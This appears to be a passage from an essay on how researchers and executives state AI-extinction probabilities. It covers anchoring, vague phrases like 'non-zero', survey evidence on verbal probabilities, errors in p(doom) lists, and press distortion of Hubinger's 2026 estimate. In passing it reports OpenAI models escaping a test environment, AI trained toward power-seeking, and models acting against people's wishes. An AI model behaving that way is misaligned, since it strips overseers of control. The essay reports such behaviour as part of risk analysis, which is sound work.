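People can also move towards a number on purpose, because they respect whoever gave it. For example, Hinton said in a question-and-answer session with METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, that his own impression of the risk was over 50 percent, but that he gave 10 to 20 percent because other people thought the risk was lower.

Hinton didn't explain how he combined these opinions, but a rough calculation shows how much he may have deferred to others. If his own view was exactly 50 percent and he thought everyone else's averaged 5 percent, he would have had to give his own view a weight of only about 22 percent to reach 15 percent, because 0.22 × 50 + 0.78 × 5 is about 14.9.

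Other researchers, unlike a wheel of fortune, may know something that Hinton missed, so deferring to them can be sensible. But he needs to know their views. In the same session, he put Yudkowsky's confidence in doom at 99.999 percent. A note in *If Anyone Builds It* corrects this figure, calling it an insane degree of confidence.

An adjusted figure can mislead people who treat it as an independent opinion. After Hubinger's post in September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) cited Hinton's 10 to 20 percent and Elon Musk's figure of up to 20 percent to show that influential people had held similar views for years. But TechSpot reported that Hinton, in a 2025 television interview, said he happened to agree with Musk on a 10 to 20 percent chance of AI taking over, which he called "just a wild guess". Readers can't tell whether the two men reached their figures independently.

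If everyone in a field moves their estimate toward other people's, as Hinton did, and keeps doing so, they will come to agree without learning anything about AI. In an invented example, Marta, Jonas and Aisha publish their p(doom)s every January, and each then moves halfway from their own number to the average of the other two.

| | Marta | Jonas | Aisha | Gap between highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
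| First January | 60% | 20% | 10% | 50 points |
| Second January | 37.5% | 27.5% | 25% | 12.5 points |
| Third January | 31.9% | 29.4% | 28.8% | 3.1 points |

The first adjustment may be sensible, but the second counts the same opinions again. By the third January, a journalist could report that three researchers all put the risk at about 30 percent, though none of them started with that estimate.

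A single stubborn and famous person has even more influence. If Marta never changes her 60 percent, and Jonas and Aisha each move halfway towards her every year and ignore each other, they will be at 50 and 47.5 percent by the third January and will keep rising towards 60. This comes closest to the original worry about one published figure. Jonas and Aisha count Marta's same opinion again every year, though nobody in the example is irrational in the way people are with a wheel.

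### Ranges and refusals

A range may also anchor later judgments, because its ends are numbers. Leike accepted a range of 10 to 90 percent moments after Wiblin suggested it, which is consistent with anchoring, although he may simply have agreed. A listener who would otherwise have said 0.1 percent might feel, after hearing that range, that anything below 10 percent is eccentric. The range would probably have little effect on someone whose estimate was already 40 percent.

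Only a range that rules out nothing carries no risk of anchoring later judgments. When a CBS interviewer asked Hinton in March 2023 for the chance of AI wiping out humanity, he laughed and answered "somewhere between, um, naught percent and 100 percent", according to the transcript in *Geoffrey Hinton—Full "not inconceivable" quote*. Nobody could anchor on that range or learn anything from it. Two years later, in an interview that Fortune covered, he gave a range of more than 1 and less than 99 percent, then agreed with Musk's much narrower range, which was the one people repeated.

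Someone who refuses to give a number adds no anchor of their own, but their listeners have usually heard other people's. If the most cautious researchers refuse, the anchors will come from the boldest. A refusal does help in a small group where nobody has given a number yet. Having everyone write down an estimate before the discussion, as FRI did in its tournament, also helps, and it keeps the information that a refusal would lose. An interviewer can do much the same by asking for the guest's number before offering one.

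For AI risk, FRI has shown directly that examples and answer format together can change the public's estimates by a factor of hundreds of thousands. The claim that a famous person's p(doom) pulls other researchers' estimates towards it still rests mainly on experiments about African countries, distances and prison sentences. A cheap survey could test that claim by telling a random half of a group of AI researchers that Hinton's own impression is over 50 percent, telling the other half that his considered view is 10 to 20 percent, and then asking everyone for their own estimate. Both statements are true, so the survey wouldn't require deception.

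## What do verbal answers such as "non-zero" tell a listener?

A researcher who doesn't want to pull listeners towards a particular figure could answer in words. But listeners often translate words into their own numbers, which may be far from what the speaker meant.

The best-known verbal answers come from people who run AI companies. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, has given much the same answer at least twice. In February 2024 the hosts of Hard Fork, a New York Times podcast, asked for his p(doom). According to a listener's write-up, *Notes on Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast with Demis Hassabis*, he replied that Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree, which indicates that nobody knows, and that putting a probability on the risk was nonsense. But he said he knew the risk was "non-zero" and "worth debating and researching carefully". He also wanted people to prepare even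 if it was relatively small, but didn't say what would count as small.

In July 2025 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Demis Hassabis how likely human civilisation was to destroy itself. Hassabis said he had no number because giving one would "imply a level of precision that is not there" (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*). He called the risk "definitely non-zero" and "probably non-negligible", and found that sobering enough. He was unsure what AI would be able to do, how fast it would take off and how controllable it would be. He thought research on the risks probably needed ten times more effort than it was getting.

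Sam Altman of OpenAI gave his answer, "big enough to take seriously", in October 2025 on the first episode of MD MEETS, a podcast hosted by Mathias Döpfner, the head of the publisher Axel Springer. In September 2026 Altman told Axios that models were becoming superhuman in many ways and that "we are just sailing in unknown waters", a remark Scribner quotes. The remark conveys worry but does not indicate a probability.

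When Fortune asked Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, in August 2026 about AI wiping out humanity, she answered, "It's not zero." She said that anything beyond that would be guessing, and added, "That's the engineer in me." *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out…* (Royle, 2026) reports that Ibrahim had signed a 2023 statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to nuclear war, and still thought it would be irresponsible not to discuss that risk. She was equally reluctant to predict a paradise, and didn't accept Elon Musk's forecast that money won't matter by 2036.

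All three are executives with companies to represent, and none is mainly a safety researcher, though Hassabis is also a Nobel Prize-winning scientist who has thought about AI safety since before he co-founded DeepMind. *Notes on Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast with Demis Hassabis* calls Hassabis's answer the wrong way to handle probabilities in one's own head but plausibly a smart way to handle public relations. It also doubts that he was being fully genuine, because he would have had to judge between people's arguments to win his Diplomacy championships.

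Outsiders can't check that suspicion, but they can judge Hassabis's reasons without it. The disagreement between Hinton and LeCun shows that the evidence hasn't settled the question. People still have to judge how likely a catastrophe is, just as a patient whose two doctors disagree about an operation has to judge how likely it is to work. Hassabis's worry about false precision is a good objection to an answer like 17.42 percent, but a much weaker one to a range like "1 to 50 percent", which nobody would call too precise.

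### What "non-zero" leaves open

Taken literally, "non-zero" rules out only a probability of exactly zero. The investor Marc Andreessen, who has given 0 percent, disagrees with Hassabis and Ibrahim, but LeCun, at less than 0.01 percent, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, at more than 95 percent, could both agree with them. People who reason with Bayes' rule rarely assign a probability of zero, so they would also call the chance of extremely unlikely events non-zero.

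In ordinary conversation, though, people rarely mention chances they consider tiny. If a surgeon says before an operation that the risk of death is "not zero", the patient will reasonably suspect that it is higher than one in a billion. An executive who says the same about extinction is at least conceding that the question isn't silly. The listener still has to guess how much more the speaker meant, and the speaker can fall back on the literal meaning if somebody objects.

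Hassabis and Altman both said more than "non-zero". Hassabis's "non-negligible" means above the level he would neglect, but he didn't name that level and he qualified the claim with "probably". Altman's "big enough to take seriously" is a claim about what people should do, which depends on the stakes as well as the probability. A one in a million chance that all 8 billion people die implies 8,000 deaths on average, and many people would take that seriously. Altman's answer is therefore compatible with one in a million and with 50 percent.

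Hassabis's remark about ten times more effort may be the most informative thing any of the three said, because a listener can compare it with what companies, including his own, spend on safety research.

### What safety researchers say in words

Safety researchers give verbal answers too, often with a claim about how AI will behave. Jan Leike, who accepted a range of 10 to 90 percent in 2023, says in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, agrees that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models are far beyond human ability. Neither gives a probability here, but a listener learns what they expect to go wrong and roughly when. If people can still supervise clearly superhuman AI systems, both will have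 been too pessimistic.

These remarks don't show how worried either man is overall, or whether he has become less worried. By contrast, Transformer reports that in January David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his probability of human extinction from AI from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Measured between the midpoints of those ranges, his odds fell by a factor of about 12. Leike also thinks that developers can improve their safeguards step by step as models improve, but a listener couldn't tell from "easy mode" whether his odds had fallen, or by how much.

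A comparison can be almost as informative as a number. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said in December that companies would have to make AI "millions of times safer" to match risks that people accept, such as those from nuclear reactors. Listeners have to look up the accepted risk themselves, but they can then work out a rough probability. If people accept a risk of 1 in 10 million, and AI is a million times too dangerous, its risk is 10 percent.

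Verbs such as "expect" and "could" leave readers with a wide range of probabilities. Axios quotes Paul Christiano's latest statement, which he wrote on joining OpenAI's board in September 2026. If people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he wrote, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it". If that happens, "most people could die". "Expect" presumably means a probability above 50 percent, while "could" commits him to very little. If readers take "expect" to mean anything from 60 to 90 percent and "could" anything from 5 to 60 percent, then for superintelligence built that way, the chance that most people die is anywhere from 3 percent (0.6 × 0.05) to 54 percent (0.9 × 0.6).

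Christiano's answer is still much more useful than "non-zero" because it states the condition, distinguishes losing control from dying, and implies that better alignment would help.

### The numbers readers attach to words

Sherman Kent, who oversaw intelligence estimates at the CIA, described the basic problem in his essay *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In 1951 his office had warned that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". A State Department official later asked him what the phrase meant. Kent said his own odds were about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, who, like his colleagues, had assumed much lower odds.

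Kent then asked the board members who had approved the estimate what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent, although they had all agreed to the same sentence. He proposed giving such words fixed meanings, so that "probable" would mean 75 percent, give or take about 12 points. On his chart, everything between certainty and impossibility lay in "the general area of possibility", and a listener who hears "non-zero" learns little more than that the speaker places extinction somewhere in that area.

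Members of the public disagree just as much about what such phrases mean. *If You Say Something Is "Likely," How Likely Do People Think It Is?* (Andrew Mauboussin and Michael Mauboussin, 2018) reports a survey of about 1,700 people on 23 words and phrases. For an event with a "real possibility", most answers fell between about 20 and 80 percent, almost the same range Kent found among his colleagues. Altman's "big enough to take seriously" is arguably vaguer than either phrase.

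An obvious remedy is to publish a list defining such terms. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, and the US intelligence agencies have each done so, but their lists differ.

| Phrase | IPCC | US intelligence agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |

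Hinton puts the probability of catastrophe at 10 to 20 percent, which is "very unlikely" by the American definitions. Few people who heard him use that phrase would guess that he had spent years warning about the danger.

Readers don't closely follow the IPCC's definitions of its probability phrases. David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por tested this in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009). They showed volunteers sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probability each phrase was meant to convey. Some volunteers saw only the words, some also had the IPCC's table of definitions, and others saw a numerical range printed beside each phrase. People tended to read the phrases as closer to 50 percent than the IPCC intended, and their readings varied with their politics and their views on climate change. The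 printed ranges brought readings closer to the official meanings, whatever the reader's politics.

In 2014 Budescu and colleagues published a much larger version of the study, with 25 samples from 24 countries, in 17 languages. People everywhere again interpreted the phrases as closer to 50 percent than intended, and printing the ranges in the text again helped.

If the same happens with AI, a sceptic who says "very unlikely" and means one in 10,000 will sound far more worried than they are, and someone who says "very likely" and means 98 percent will sound less worried than they are. "Non-zero" wasn't among the phrases in these studies, so they don't show what probability listeners typically take it to mean.

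Where the numbers appear also matters. Bonnie Wintle and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities: Very likely to be somewhat more confusing than numbers*, gave 924 people statements that used the American intelligence phrases. On average, readers' interpretations matched the official meanings 32 percent of the time with no guidance and 66 percent of the time when the numbers followed each phrase in brackets. Putting the numbers in a clickable table, or in a box that appeared under the mouse pointer, didn't help substantially.

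*Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) compared words, numbers and a combination of both in an experiment with 1,202 people. Numbers alone worked as well as the combination, and both worked better than words alone. So Hassabis's listeners would understand him much better if he followed "non-negligible" with "by which I mean more than 1 percent". They would understand him about as well if he gave only the number.

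Words slant an answer by drawing attention to one outcome over the other. In experiments that Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun published in 1999, people advised a friend on whether to try a new migraine treatment. They recommended it far more often when told there was "some possibility" it would help than when told this was "quite uncertain", even though people attach similar probabilities to the two phrases. The first phrase draws attention to success and the second to failure. Similarly, "not zero" draws attention to extinction and "very unlikely" to survival, so two speakers who privately put the probability at 5 percent could leave quite different impressions.

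### Arnold's case for ranges

Raymond Arnold, who wrote *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, thinks most people should answer with something like "idk somewhere between X and Y%". He prefers this to words such as "probably" or "very unlikely" because people mean different things by them, and "common units" help avoid misunderstandings. He also sees no use in giving a p(doom) more precisely than you can credibly claim to be calibrated. A range therefore suits someone who shares Hassabis's worry about precision.

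The research mostly supports Arnold. Kent's colleagues found out that they disagreed only because an outsider happened to ask. They could have found out in a minute if each had written down a pair of numbers.

A range can still be ambiguous, since "10 to 90 percent" can express ignorance, different definitions of doom or a limit on how confident anyone can reasonably be. Speakers can also use numbers as loosely as words, and common units help only if they mean the numbers they give. Axios suggests that inside an AI lab, a p(doom) of 10 percent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Outsiders hear it as they would hear an airline's safety chief give one-in-ten odds of disaster.

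Even if Ibrahim has no bounds in mind, she could probably say whether extinction is more likely than a coin landing heads, and whether it is more likely than winning a one-in-a-million lottery. If she answered no to the first and yes to the second, her listeners would know that she put it between one in a million and 50 percent. That range is huge, but unlike "not zero", it contradicts both Yudkowsky and anyone who thinks the risk is negligible. If she couldn't answer either question, "I don't know" would be clearer than "It's not zero".

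### Do listeners trust an adviser who is unsure?

An executive might avoid giving a wide range for fear of looking ignorant. For *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons ran 11 studies with 4,806 participants to test whether a similar fear is justified. People received advice about an uncertain event, such as the result of a sports match, made their own forecast, and then rated the advice or chose between advisers.

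People gave better ratings to advisers who sounded confident. But they didn't rate advisers lower for giving uncertain advice, such as a probability, instead of a flat prediction. When they had to choose between two advisers, they were more likely to pick the one whose advice was uncertain. These findings are consistent, because someone can say with complete confidence that a team has a 60 percent chance of winning. If they carry over to AI, listeners should respond better to "I'm confident that nobody can give a narrower range than 5 to 50 percent" than to "Anything narrower would just be me guessing".

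In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues studied uncertainty about facts rather than forecasts. They ran five experiments with 5,780 people in total, including one on the BBC News website. Readers saw a figure, such as one on unemployment or migration, alone, with a numerical range, or with a verbal statement that it was uncertain and might be higher or lower. They noticed the uncertainty in every format. Their trust in the figure and its source fell only slightly, mostly when the uncertainty was in words, and a numerical range reduced it little or not at all.

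Both studies suggest that speakers lose less trust by giving a range than they may fear, and that they lose more by being vague. But the ranges were much narrower than 10 to 90 percent, and the subjects were familiar. People know that sports results are uncertain, whereas many may expect AI developers to know whether AI will kill them. Executives also have more than trust to worry about. If a chief executive says "5 to 50 percent," listeners could demand that the company stop because they think the answer is honest.

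### Scales for how hard alignment will be

A listener learns more from a word that belongs to an ordered list, because choosing it rules out the others. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes three scenarios for how difficult it could be to make advanced AI safe. In the optimistic scenario, existing techniques are largely sufficient, and safety failures are very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is a possible or even plausible outcome, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, safety is essentially unsolvable, so nobody should develop or deploy very advanced AI.

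Anthropic also says what it would do in each case. In an optimistic world, it would help speed up the benefits of AI and perhaps help policymakers with other problems, such as shifts in power between countries. In an intermediate world, it would look for safe training methods and spread them. In a pessimistic world, it would collect evidence that safety techniques can't work and "sound the alarm". In a nearly pessimistic one, it might push for a halt to AI development while safety research continued. Readers can check the company's actions against these plans, which they can't do with an executive's answer of "non-zero".

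It is hard to know which scenario is real, because the most pessimistic ones might look optimistic until somebody builds very powerful AI. The company's answer is to act as if it might be in a pessimistic scenario until it has sufficient evidence that it isn't.

The essay gives no probabilities for the scenarios. When Anthropic posted it on LessWrong, a reader asked for them. An employee declined to give an official distribution but said the staff's views averaged out to something close to a uniform prior, which puts roughly equal weight on every possibility. The employee added that a 33 percent chance of the pessimistic scenario would be "absolutely terrifying".

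That third depends on dividing the spectrum into three. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, a LessWrong post from July 2023, uses a more detailed scale, and equal weights there would give the hardest level only 10 percent. Nor is the chance of a pessimistic scenario a p(doom), since the world could be in one and stop in time. Suppose that each scenario has a one in three chance, and that the chance of catastrophe is 1 percent in the optimistic scenario, 30 in the intermediate one and 80 in the pessimistic one. The total is 37 percent. If governments would probably halt development once they saw the evidence, the last two figures might be 10 and 40, and the total would be 17 percent. (All of these figures are invented.)

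Another LessWrong reader was frustrated by the even spread, which could be read charitably as taking every view seriously, or uncharitably as giving the company enough "wiggle room" to justify building ever larger models whatever the objection, because the company can always appeal to a different scenario. This is a fair complaint. The plan for a pessimistic world would bind the company much more tightly if it specified the evidence that would trigger the alarm.

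Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, drew a related scale in 2023. It rates the difficulty of alignment from "trivial" to "impossible", with the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P vs. NP (a famous unsolved problem in mathematics) as the steps in between. His graph shows how different groups spread their beliefs along this scale.

Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, uses these labels to explain his worry. If developers only have to train away bad behaviour that they can easily detect, he considers the problem trivial or like the steam engine, and he doesn't expect them to fail. But he thinks it could well be as hard as Apollo, and that researchers haven't seen much evidence against this. He says the missing evidence would come from supervising a system smarter than its supervisors, which nobody has really tried because people can still check what current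 models do. He is somewhat sceptical that the problem is as hard as P vs. NP.

But readers disagree about what the labels mean. *How hard a problem is alignment* points out that answering Olah's question requires first working out how hard each label is. Some readers take "steam engine" to mean the total effort needed, in which case the line could show hours of work. Others take it to mean the same kind of safety problem. The difference matters because engineers learned to make steam engines safe partly from boilers that exploded and killed people. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, whose full title ends "then we likely still die", rejects Hubinger's confidence about that part of the scale. It blames governments and developers for not taking the risk seriously enough.

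Hubinger also estimated the risk from three ways in which training might produce dangerous AI. In early 2024 he gave a 5 to 10 percent chance that scaling up a model's initial training on text would be a catastrophic problem by itself. He gave 10 to 15 percent for later training that accidentally favours a malign character, and 20 to 25 percent for training on long real-world tasks that reward seeking power. By November 2025 he had lowered the first estimate to 1 to 5 percent, and he still considered the third risk the most concerning.

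Combining these figures into one overall probability requires an assumption about how often the three problems occur together. If they never did, the 2024 figures would give a total of 35 to 50 percent. If they were independent, the total would be about 32 to 43 percent, and if the smaller ones occurred only alongside the largest, it would be 20 to 25 percent. In the comments on *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger said that he put less than 50 percent on each problem leading to catastrophe, and so found it "quite plausible that this will just work out". That is compatible with the estimate he gave ten months later, of a more than 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone within a decade, though the number might surprise somebody who had read only the phrase.

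### Risk levels in official reports

AI companies use verbal levels when they assess particular models. In a 2025 pilot report, Anthropic assessed the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 would act on its own against people's wishes in ways that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe. It judged this risk very low but not completely negligible, and reached almost the same verdict on Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026.

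The wording resembles Hassabis's "non-negligible" but is much more informative. It covers one model and one kind of failure, "very low" gives a rough upper limit, and outside reviewers can check the many pages of supporting argument for weak steps. Still, the phrases used for the two models are nearly identical, so nobody can tell from them whether the risk doubled or halved. Small risks can also add up. If "very low" means 0.1 percent per model, and companies release 50 such models with independent risks, the chance of at least one such failure is about 5 percent.

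OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) classifies models by what they can do, not by how likely a disaster is. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and one with "Critical" capability could open up new ones. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a "High" model, and while it is still developing a "Critical" one. A reader who learns that a model is "High" therefore knows roughly what it can do and what the company has promised to do about it, but not how likely the safeguards are to fail.

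The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), which Yoshua Bengio chairs, has to describe the views of a whole field. Scribner cites its conclusion that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control. The report describes disagreement about whether future systems might. Some experts consider loss of control implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention because it would be so severe. This separates a fairly firm finding about the present from an open question about the future, whereas "non-zero" blurs the two. But a minister who reads "some" and "others" can't tell whether the experts are evenly split or one group is tiny.

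## How do the press and published lists report these answers?

Jan Leike's entry in Wikipedia's table of notable p(doom) values was "10–90%" on 5 December 2026. Readers can't tell from the entry that Rob Wiblin proposed the range, or that Leike had just questioned the point of asking.

The date is wrong too. Leike's entry relies on a Fast Company article from December 2023, but the table dates it 12 July 2023, before the podcast with Wiblin came out. The entries for Grady Booch and Dan Hendrycks rely on the same article and are dated 7 December 2023, so an editor probably misread 12/07/2023.

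Shane Legg's entry, "c. 5–50%", has a bigger error. He gave those figures in a questionnaire in 2011, for the chance of extinction within about a year of human-level AI if the AI was badly done. The table dates them 23 May 2025, which the article's reference list gives as the day an editor looked up the questionnaire. A reader would reasonably think the chief AGI scientist of Google DeepMind had recently made a general estimate of the risk.

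Some entries have also changed even though the person had said nothing new. The table below compares a March 2026 copy of the article *P(doom)* with the December version.

| Person | Answer | March 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | "around, like, 20 per cent" | 50% | 20% |
| Holden Karnofsky | little sympathy for odds below 10 or above 90 percent | 50% | 10–90% |
| Paul Christiano | 22% for AI takeover, 46% for humanity irreversibly messing up its future | 50% | 50%, with a breakdown in a footnote |
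| Demis Hassabis | "non-zero", and putting a number on it is nonsense | >0% | >0% |
| Sam Altman | "big enough to take seriously" | >0% | >0%, with his words in a footnote |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | people shouldn't use p(doom) | >95% | >95% |

Bengio told ABC News in July 2023 that he based his 20 percent estimate on several inputs, including a 50 percent chance that AI would reach human-level abilities within a decade and a greater than 50 percent chance that AI or people would then turn the technology against humanity at scale. Those two multiply to more than 25 percent, so other considerations must have lowered his estimate to 20. The March copy mistakenly gave one of the inputs, 50 percent, as his p(doom). Someone who compared the two versions might conclude that Bengio had become much less worried during 2026.

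The table's new entry for Karnofsky presents the limits he set for other people's estimates as his own p(doom). A footnote quotes the remark behind it, in which he says he doesn't have much sympathy for anyone who puts the odds of AI takeover "under 10% or over 90%". He was discussing a "nearcast", a scenario in which powerful AI arrives soon, and criticising other people's overconfidence. He could have written the same sentence if his own estimate was 15 percent or 70 percent. The earlier entry of 50 percent came from an article in The Spectator and at least looked like a best guess.

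### Words into symbols

">0%" means the same as "non-zero", but it leaves out what a listener would have inferred from Hassabis's decision to say it, and it conveys "big enough to take seriously" poorly. The entry for Booch, a software engineer, is "c. 0%". He compares the chance of doom to the chance that all the oxygen in his room moves to one corner and suffocates him. That chance is also above zero, so ">0%" would describe his view just as well as Altman's.

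Yudkowsky's ">95%" may be a fair guess at what he believes, given the title of his book. But the entry has no date and no note about his objections to the whole exercise, so he appears to be an ordinary participant in it. Neel Nanda, who also declined to give a number, isn't in the table at all. (The March copy did have room for Roko Mijic, at "-60%–-50%". Mijic had posted on X that his p(doom) was negative 50 percent, which no probability can be. The entry was gone by December.)

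The December version is better than the March one in several ways. Its footnotes include Geoffrey Irving's condition that somebody builds superintelligence, the ten-year limit on Evan Hubinger's estimate, and Scott Aaronson's remark that his range depends on the definition of doom. But anyone who copies the figures into an article or a slide will probably leave out the footnotes.

### Ranking people by p(doom)

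PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values* ranks people from most to least worried, so each person needs a single position. Leike is between the technology entrepreneur Emad Mostaque and Christiano, who are both at 50 percent in Wikipedia's table. Fifty percent is the midpoint of Leike's range, but he never said he considered catastrophe as likely as not. Ranking him by his lower bound would put him near Elon Musk, and ranking him by his upper bound would put him near Yudkowsky.

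The list also includes other risks of death for comparison. Ten trigger pulls of Russian roulette fall between the estimates of Yudkowsky and Hendrycks, and one pull falls between those of Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Lina Khan. With one bullet in six chambers and a spin before each pull, the chance of death is 1 in 6, or about 17 percent, for one pull and 1 − (5/6)^10, or about 84 percent, for ten. These comparisons probably help people who have no feeling for what 17 percent means, but they also make a researcher's hunch look as reliable as a probability calculated from the number of chambers in a revolver.

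PauseAI warns that people define doom differently and often don't specify a time period. But a ranking has no obvious place for a verbal answer, and PauseAI's includes neither Altman nor Hassabis.

The chart on Simon Fraser University's website avoids part of this problem by drawing each range as a bar. A bar from 10 to 90 percent overlaps almost every other answer, so readers are unlikely to judge whether that person is more worried than someone who said 50 percent. But the bar looks the same whatever the speaker meant by the range, and a person who gives no figure has no bar. A list could at least include an entry such as "asked in 2025, declined", with the reason.

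### What happens to an average when people refuse?

Leaving out refusals can change an average a lot. Suppose a reporter asks ten researchers for their p(doom). Six answer 2, 5, 10, 20, 60 and 80 percent, and four decline. The reporter writes that the researchers' average is 29.5 percent.

If the four who declined privately think 5, 10, 10 and 15 percent, the average of all ten is 21.7 percent. If they privately think 50, 60, 70 and 80 percent, it is 43.7 percent. The median varies even more in this example, from 15 percent for the six who answered to 10 percent for all ten in the first case and 55 percent in the second. A reporter who knows nothing about the missing four can say only that the average of all ten is between 17.7 percent, if all four think the chance is zero, and 57.7 percent, if all four are certain of catastrophe. If one of the four has an imprecise credence, with no best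 guess, the ten opinions have no average.

People who refuse to give a number are probably not a random sample of researchers, so leaving them out may bias the average. Yudkowsky refuses, although he is about as worried as anyone. An executive may refuse because any number would embarrass the company, and a sceptic may refuse because the question seems silly. Including these groups would move the average in different directions, and nobody knows how many people are in each. A reporter can easily fix part of this problem by writing "six of the ten researchers we asked gave a number".

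One-sided bounds cause a smaller distortion. If a seventh researcher had said "more than 10 percent", the reporter would probably enter 10 in the spreadsheet, although the researcher gave it only as a lower bound. In September 2026, several publications did something similar with one post on X.

### "More than 10 percent"

On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all" by the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt. He also said many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding phrases for the press but express fear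 in private. If he is right, some people in the industry who give verbal answers hold more definite opinions than they state.

Coxon didn't give a probability. Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He then gave his own estimate: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned.

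Hubinger's one sentence about probability contained a floor and a period, and made clear that the opinion was his own. Reporters and commentators lost all of these in different places:

- Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, turned the floor into a flat 10 percent. The article's summary also added the condition "without proper safeguards", which isn't in the original post.
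- The headlines at CBS News and CNBC kept "more than 10%" but dropped the decade.
- A CNN story carried by a local television station, Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, had Hubinger putting the chance at "under 10%", presumably because somebody misread the > sign.
- The summary of The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* attributed to "his company" the belief that AI could kill all humans within a decade, although Hubinger had given the decade only with his personal estimate.

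Scribner's write-up for Axios called the same floor a "non-zero chance". Within about a day, different reports had put Hubinger's estimate of the risk above 10 percent, at 10 percent, below 10 percent, or above zero.

Other reporters were more careful. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* quoted the sentence in full and explained that it was a personal estimate, not a company forecast or a measurement. Gold and colleagues reversed the number, but they did report Hubinger's follow-up post. In it he pointed out that Anthropic acknowledges the concern in its own risk report but thinks present AI has little chance of gaining that kind of power. When CNN asked Anthropic for comment, the company referred it to this post.

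### Why did so many people see it?

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Coxon's post had 115 million views by Wednesday, the day after he published it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) put the total at 142 million by Thursday, and *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) cited a Bloomberg figure of more than 150 million. One person can account for several of these views. For comparison, Leike's post about resigning from OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and the resignation of Mrinank Sharma, another Anthropic safety researcher, drew about 1 million in February 2026.

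The comparison comes from Lichtenberg (2026), *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, which attributes the attention mainly to timing. Opposition to data centres had grown into a majority view that spring, and politicians of both parties had started to act on it. In July, news also broke that OpenAI models had escaped a test environment. Lichtenberg also considers an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible just because they keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the number of views isn't evidence of whether Coxon is right.

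Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, has a similar explanation. He compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground, and says the ground had dried out by September. He also notes that Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal, and that Daniel Kokotajlo appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day.

It's hard to say how much Hubinger's number contributed, because the post with 150 million views contained no number. Axios wrote that Hubinger's support made the warning "vastly more explosive", and the CNN story also credits him with drawing attention to it. But his reply also contained an endorsement from a senior employee who was staying at the company and an admission that the company had no plan, either of which could have caused a scandal without the 10 percent figure.

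Amodei, Hubinger's own chief executive, had told Axios a year earlier that there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly". His figure was higher than Hubinger's floor and he was a more important person, but his statement caused much less trouble. The timing may explain the difference. The wording may also explain it, because people can take "really, really badly" to mean something survivable, which they can't do with "kill all humans". Being clear about the event may therefore have caused Hubinger more trouble than giving a number. Lambert thinks that estimating the chance of annihilation is useless, and he puts it so low that he doesn't think it's worth discussing, but he credits Hubinger with at least being clear about which event he meant.

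### A gaffe, a sales pitch or a confession

According to Axios, many people saw Hubinger's post as either a "nightmare communications gaffe" or a "calculated dose of fear marketing". Anthropic was weeks away from going public at a valuation that could reach $2 trillion.

In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argues that insiders who warn of extinction are really saying that their own work is supremely important and needs unprecedented investment, and that this distracts from the damage AI already does. Serazio, a professor of communication, makes a milder argument in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026). He accepts that the risks can be real, but thinks that warning people AI can wipe out civilisation also suggests that "it can surely handle some work emails on your behalf," which helps sell the technology whether or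 not anyone intends it to.

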